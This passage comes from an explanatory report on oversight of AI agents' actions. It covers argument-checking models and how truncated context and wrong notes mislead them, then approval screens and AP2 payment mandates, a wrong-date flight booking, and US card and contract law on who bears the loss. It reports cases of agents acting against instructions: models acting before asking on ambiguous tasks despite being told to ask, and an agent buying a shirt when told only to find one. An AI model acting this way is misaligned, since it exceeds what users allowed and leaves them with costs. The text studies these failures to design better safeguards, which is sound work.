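- If the results list their teams, the model in the fifth step may conclude that only an email to Chen makes sense. In the formal definition, any supported alternative to the proposed call is grounds for blocking it. But the software, as She and colleagues describe it, counts the supported actions without comparing them with the proposed one. One action is not too many, so the email to Kumar passes unless the fourth step has caught it.
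- If the agent searched only the customer success directory, Kumar is the only Alex in sight and the email passes. An entity gate that looked up the candidates itself might have found Chen.

Current agents often guess when a request could refer to more than one item. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on office tasks, one of which was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two of her messages had that subject. On ambiguous tasks, the models took a write action before asking the user in 38.8 percent of runs, although they had been instructed to ask. The rate was 20.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Tracing the email's identifier to its source would not catch a wrong choice, because both emails are in the mailbox.

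Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested how visible text misleads models that check arguments. They placed the right value in a tool result among seven wrong ones, then cut the result so that the checker saw some of the wrong values but not the right one. They measured how often a checker scored a correct value above a wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. For all four checkers, this rate fell from at least 91.9 percent to between 39.8 and 49.0 percent. A contact list cut off after Kumar could have the same effect.

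Quoting an argument's source can make a checker less reliable. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the agent's history and showed four checkers the surrounding text. Three of them each accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values. The largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two, so stronger models may be better at rejecting them, but the researchers did not test the leading commercial models.

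To fix this, they have a second model read the full history without seeing the proposed value and write down what the value should be and why. The checker then reads this note. This is similar to the Northwind workflows, where the second model reread the request without seeing the misleading entry. The table gives the same measure for a set of multi-step tasks. The middle column uses quotations that support the proposed value, as ProvenanceGuard does, but not ProvenanceGuard's full procedure.

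| Checker | Shortened history | With supporting quotations | With the second model's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 63.4% | 69.6% | 85.6% |
| Jev | 75.0% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 64.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.9% | 88.1% | 95.1% |

The note also helps with correct values that nobody stated. Seven checkers accepted correct defaults that appeared in a tool's description but were not mentioned by the user 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values visible in the conversation. A checker could similarly reject the correct number for Mia Kim's free bag, since she never stated it.

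But the checkers rely on the note even when it is wrong. When Ma and colleagues replaced the right value in the note with a mistake that a real model had made, acceptance of that mistake rose by 20 to 58 points. If the second model also picks Kumar, the checker will probably approve the email. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend that a person, or a check independent of the judging model, review any high-stakes call.

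## Approval screens, payment mandates and who bears the loss

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, requires a person to review every purchase before an agent can pay. It works with dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is available for now only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The approval screen stops a wrong booking only if the user notices the mistake. If they don't, card rules and contract law offer little help, because under both, a person who approves a purchase is presumed to have wanted it.

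### From basket to card charge

Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes how a purchase works:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet, which they have to do only once.
2. The agent puts together the purchase.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
4. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
5. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
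6. The merchant charges the token, and the charge appears on the real card.

With ChatGPT Wallet, neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card number. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*). Users keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and merchants still handle delivery and returns.

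The token and the fingerprint mainly protect against theft. They show that the cardholder approved the payment, but not that the basket contains what the cardholder asked for.

Suppose a user types "Get me a flight to Chicago on Friday evening" on Monday 7 December 2026. The agent chooses the right airline and a $300 ticket, but for Friday 18 December instead of Friday 11 December. The card is correct and both flights cost the same, so the user can spot the mistake only in the item description.

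| Item on the approval screen | What the user could notice |
|---|---|
| New York to Chicago, 1 adult | Nothing |
| New York to Chicago, 18 December | The wrong date, if they remember that this Friday is the 11th |
| New York to Chicago, Friday 18 December, 11 days from now | The wrong date, without checking a calendar |

Someone who books a flight by hand has already picked the date from a calendar when the payment page shows it again, but someone who uses an agent may be seeing the date there for the first time.

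Research on older approval screens suggests that many users won't look closely at what an agent asks them to approve. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17 percent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3 percent of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A $300 charge probably gets more attention than a list of permissions, but a user who has already approved dozens of correct purchases may stop reading the details.

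### Two signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for agents, merchants and payment companies, creates more detailed evidence of a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is now continuing the work.

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's current specification, requires two mandates for every purchase. Mandates are digitally signed documents that authorise an agent to do something. The signature lets others check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

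| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | The basket, as signed by the merchant | The payee, amount and payment method |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The wallet provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |
| What it proves | The agent had authority to buy this basket | The agent had authority to pay this amount for it |

According to the documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related shopping standard, the first mandate protects the business and the second protects the funds. UCP (2026) makes both compulsory when the two standards work together.

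Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the basket. If anyone changed the flight's date after the user approved it, the hash would no longer match and the merchant would have to reject the order.

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase with the user present. The merchant signs the basket, and the agent writes the contents of the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. The agent passes these to a "trusted surface", which displays them, checks the user's identity and signs them once the user agrees. The agent then sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet provider, receives a payment token, and gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the basket and starts the payment, and signed receipts complete the record.

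The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, not a language model. Otherwise, a model summarising the basket for the user could write "11 December" above a ticket for the 18th.

A payment mandate does not prevent the mistake in the Chicago example. The airline signs a basket with a ticket for 18 December, the screen shows that basket, and the user approves it. When the airline checks the mandate, the date matches its own offer. The checks test whether the documents agree, and all of them contain the agent's wrong date.

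AP2 lets merchants and shopping standards decide what a basket contains, so the approval screen may not even show a booking's date. In the specification's example, the basket for a pair of trainers lists a product number, title, price and quantity. That is enough for shoes, but a flight also needs a date.

### What the record proves

In a dispute, the mandates would prove that the airline offered a ticket for 18 December at $300 and that somebody with a valid signing key approved it. If the airline had then issued a ticket for the 19th, the record would show that the airline was at fault. But here the agent got the date wrong, and the record counts against the user because it shows that the 18th was approved. The mandates do not have to include the user's original message, so they may not show that the user wanted the 11th.

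AP2 allows mandates to be signed with either the user's own credential or, under a "trusted agent provider" model, the key of the agent's provider. An airline that trusts the provider may find the provider's signature sufficient. But if the user later claims that the provider's screen never showed the date, the evidence of approval was signed by the company the user is blaming.

Aashis Luitel's Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a similar gap. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

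Luitel proposes that the provider turn the user's request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts. For the shirt, the limits would include a ban on buying. For the flight, they would need to include the date. The provider would also keep the original request, so that an investigator could see whether the mistake arose when the provider turned it into limits.

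EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the different companies' records.

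### Buying while the user is away

OpenAI plans to reduce the number of approvals. According to the statement in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the company expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits such as spending caps, purchase categories or time periods. Users would approve those purchases in advance, with biometric checks and clear records of what they had authorised.

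Wagman (2026) welcomes the change in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent".

AP2 already supports purchases without the user present. The user signs "open" mandates, which set conditions instead of approving a particular basket. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check whether the purchase meets the conditions.

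AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two types of condition for the basket, a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items. The merchant checks each item by its ID. An airline could include the date in the ID:

```json
{
  "id": "NYC-CHI-2026-12-11-1830",
  "title": "New York to Chicago, Friday 11 December, 18:30"
}
```

A ticket for 18 December would then have a different ID, and the airline would reject the order. If the ID covered only the route and type of ticket, both dates would pass. Developers can also add new types of condition, so a travel company could create one for dates.

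AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes an execution date condition, which limits when the payment happens but not when the passenger travels.

| Condition the user sets in advance | Result for the 18 December ticket |
|---|---|
| Spend at most $400 | Passes |
| Buy only from this airline | Passes |
| Buy only travel | Passes |
| Pay by 11 December | Passes, because the agent pays on the 7th |
| Buy only an item whose ID includes 11 December | Blocked |
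| Travel on 11 December (a new type of condition) | Blocked |

The limits OpenAI mentions are the kind listed in the first few rows of the table. They would cap the damage from a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but they may not prevent a booking for the wrong date, because it usually costs no more than a booking for the right one.

Even the last two conditions work only if the agent has understood the request. If it took "Friday" to mean the 18th when it wrote the mandate, it would look for a ticket for the 18th and every check would pass. AP2 tries to catch this mistake earlier. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back to the user what it thinks it should buy, and the user to confirm it. The user still has to notice the wrong date in these instructions, before seeing any ticket. A merchant that is unsure whether an order meets the conditions can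 also bring the user back to approve it.

Conditions in a mandate can contain the same cents-and-dollars errors as tool calls. The Payment Mandate page defines a purchase limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50, which looks like dollars. Read as cents, that limit would block any purchase over about a dollar. Another example on the same page correctly writes a $200 limit as 20000.

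### Debit and credit card rules

If the user discovers the mistake after the free cancellation period has ended, they may want to dispute the charge. In the United States, the rules for disputes depend on the type of card.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under the definition quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

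The Chicago payment fits this definition badly:

- **A person other than the consumer.** The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, in the text reproduced by Lexaris, and software is neither. If the agent is only the user's tool, the user initiated the payment.
- **No actual authority.** If the company that runs the agent initiated the payment, it did so with the user's permission. In the case of ChatGPT Wallet, the user also approved this particular purchase.
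- **No benefit.** The user has a valid ticket, though for the wrong day. A bank could argue that this is a benefit.

Another problem is that the exception for shared access may cover payments made by agents. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device in its rules as "a card, code, or other means of access" to an account. A payment token could well qualify, so a user who lets an agent pay with one may have given the agent access under the rule.

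Under the regulation's official commentary, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers until they notify the bank. A bank could apply the same rule to an agent that books the wrong Friday. The user would then be liable for that booking, and notifying the bank would protect them only from later mistakes.

Consumers have much stronger protection against theft. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a bank can make them bear part of the loss from an unauthorised transfer only if it gave them certain information beforehand, and only up to a limit. These protections don't apply if the transfer counts as authorised.

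Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It also defines authority more broadly, since use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for the cardholder. An airline that receives a valid token and a signed mandate would have good reason to believe this about an agent.

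Credit card users can also dispute billing errors, including charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The second ground would fit if the user had bought a ticket for the 11th and the airline had issued one for the 18th, but here the airline delivered what the order specified. The user could argue that they never accepted the ticket, but the approval record would count against them. Another part of Regulation Z lets cardholders raise some claims against a merchant with the card issuer, but it is hard to see what the airline did wrong.

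### The contract with the airline

The user might instead try to cancel the contract. Two sections of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, are relevant here.

Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The Act defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include ordinary ordering software, so an AI agent should qualify. The user therefore can't escape the contract merely because software placed the order.

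Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, must not have benefited from what they received, and must follow reasonable instructions for returning it. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no confirmation page.

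| Section 10 requires | What happened with the Chicago ticket |
|---|---|
| The individual made the error | The user's agent made it |
| The individual was dealing with someone else's electronic agent | The agent belonged to the user's side |
| There was no chance to prevent or correct the error | The user saw an approval screen, though perhaps without the date |

A user who gave an ambiguous instruction might claim the error as their own, but the second requirement would remain a problem.

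Another part of section 10 may become more useful as mandates spread. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can undo a mistake that the other would have caught by following it. Suppose the user signed an open mandate for travel on 11 December, the agent booked the wrong date, and the airline skipped the check that AP2 requires. The user could argue that the check was an agreed security procedure and would have caught the error. This argument would not help if the mandate contained the wrong date or did not include the date as a condition.

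When neither rule applies, section 10 leaves the matter to the contract and the general law of mistake. Courts are usually reluctant to cancel a contract over one side's mistake if the other side had no reason to know about it. Here the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake, because a ticket for 18 December is an ordinary purchase.

European rules lead to a similar result. The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised once the payer has consented to it, and UK law uses much the same test. EU consumers can withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but that right does not cover flights.

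### Nearby court decisions

Courts have decided cases about mistakes by automated systems, but the two best-known examples differ from the Chicago booking in important ways.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The case supports holding a company liable for what its software tells customers. But that chatbot belonged to the seller, whereas the agent in the Chicago example acts for the buyer, so an airline could use the same reasoning to argue that the buyer is responsible for the agent.

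In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs always gave the same output for the same input. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer cannot predict each booking. The ruling also suggests that a court might enforce even an obviously strange purchase if nobody on the seller's side knew it was a mistake.

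The official commentary to Regulation E gives a family member and a co-worker, but not an AI agent, as examples of people who exceed their authority. Wagman writes that no rule currently determines who bears the loss when an agent spends within its limits but against the user's wishes.

### Who should pay

In Wagman's example, an agent booking a family holiday stays within the $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, so no one has failed under the existing rules.

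| Who could pay | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| User | Chose to use the agent and may have approved the date | May have given a clear instruction and seen an unclear screen |
| Agent provider | Its model misread the request, and it controls how the agent asks questions | Cannot always tell a mistake from a change of plans |
| Merchant | May be able to resell the seat | Sold exactly what the order specified |
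| Card issuer | Can spread losses over many customers | Usually sees the merchant and amount, not the request |

At present, users will probably bear the loss when an agent makes a wrong purchase. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-checking company Nametag, who says that banks hold users responsible for an agent's purchases once they have authorised the agent. The article compares this to lending someone a credit card. It also reports that American Express is the only card company to offer protection against incorrect purchases by AI, but does not give the terms. It suggests that other users limit their losses by using a separate account with a small balance.

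AP2's developers do not try to settle who bears the loss either. Their documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies as parties who might bear it, and the developers aim to provide evidence that card networks can use to set rules. Wagman doubts that the companies writing such standards will agree on liability, because each would prefer somebody else to bear the loss.

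She suggests asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the Chicago ticket, that was probably not the airline or the card issuer, since neither could have known which Friday the user meant. If the approval screen clearly showed "Friday 18 December, 11 days from now", the user could have prevented the mistake by reading one line. If the screen left out the date, or if the agent bought the ticket while the user was away, the provider was better placed to prevent the mistake, because it could have shown the date or asked which Friday the user meant.

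Making providers pay for these mistakes might not be very expensive. If one booking in a thousand has a wrong date and each mistake costs $300 (both figures are invented), the average loss is 30 cents per booking. A provider could add that to its price or buy insurance, and would save money by reducing its errors. At an error rate of one in fifty, the average loss would rise to $6 per booking, and the provider would have a strong reason to ask more questions or to keep agents away from nonrefundable tickets.

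The main difficulty is false claims. A user whose plans change could say that they had always wanted the 11th, and the provider would have to check the original conversation. The provider holds that record, so an honest user may also struggle to prove a real mistake. Wagman cites a card industry precedent that made companies that had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. A similar rule for agents could make the provider pay whenever it cannot produce the user's request and the screen the user approved.
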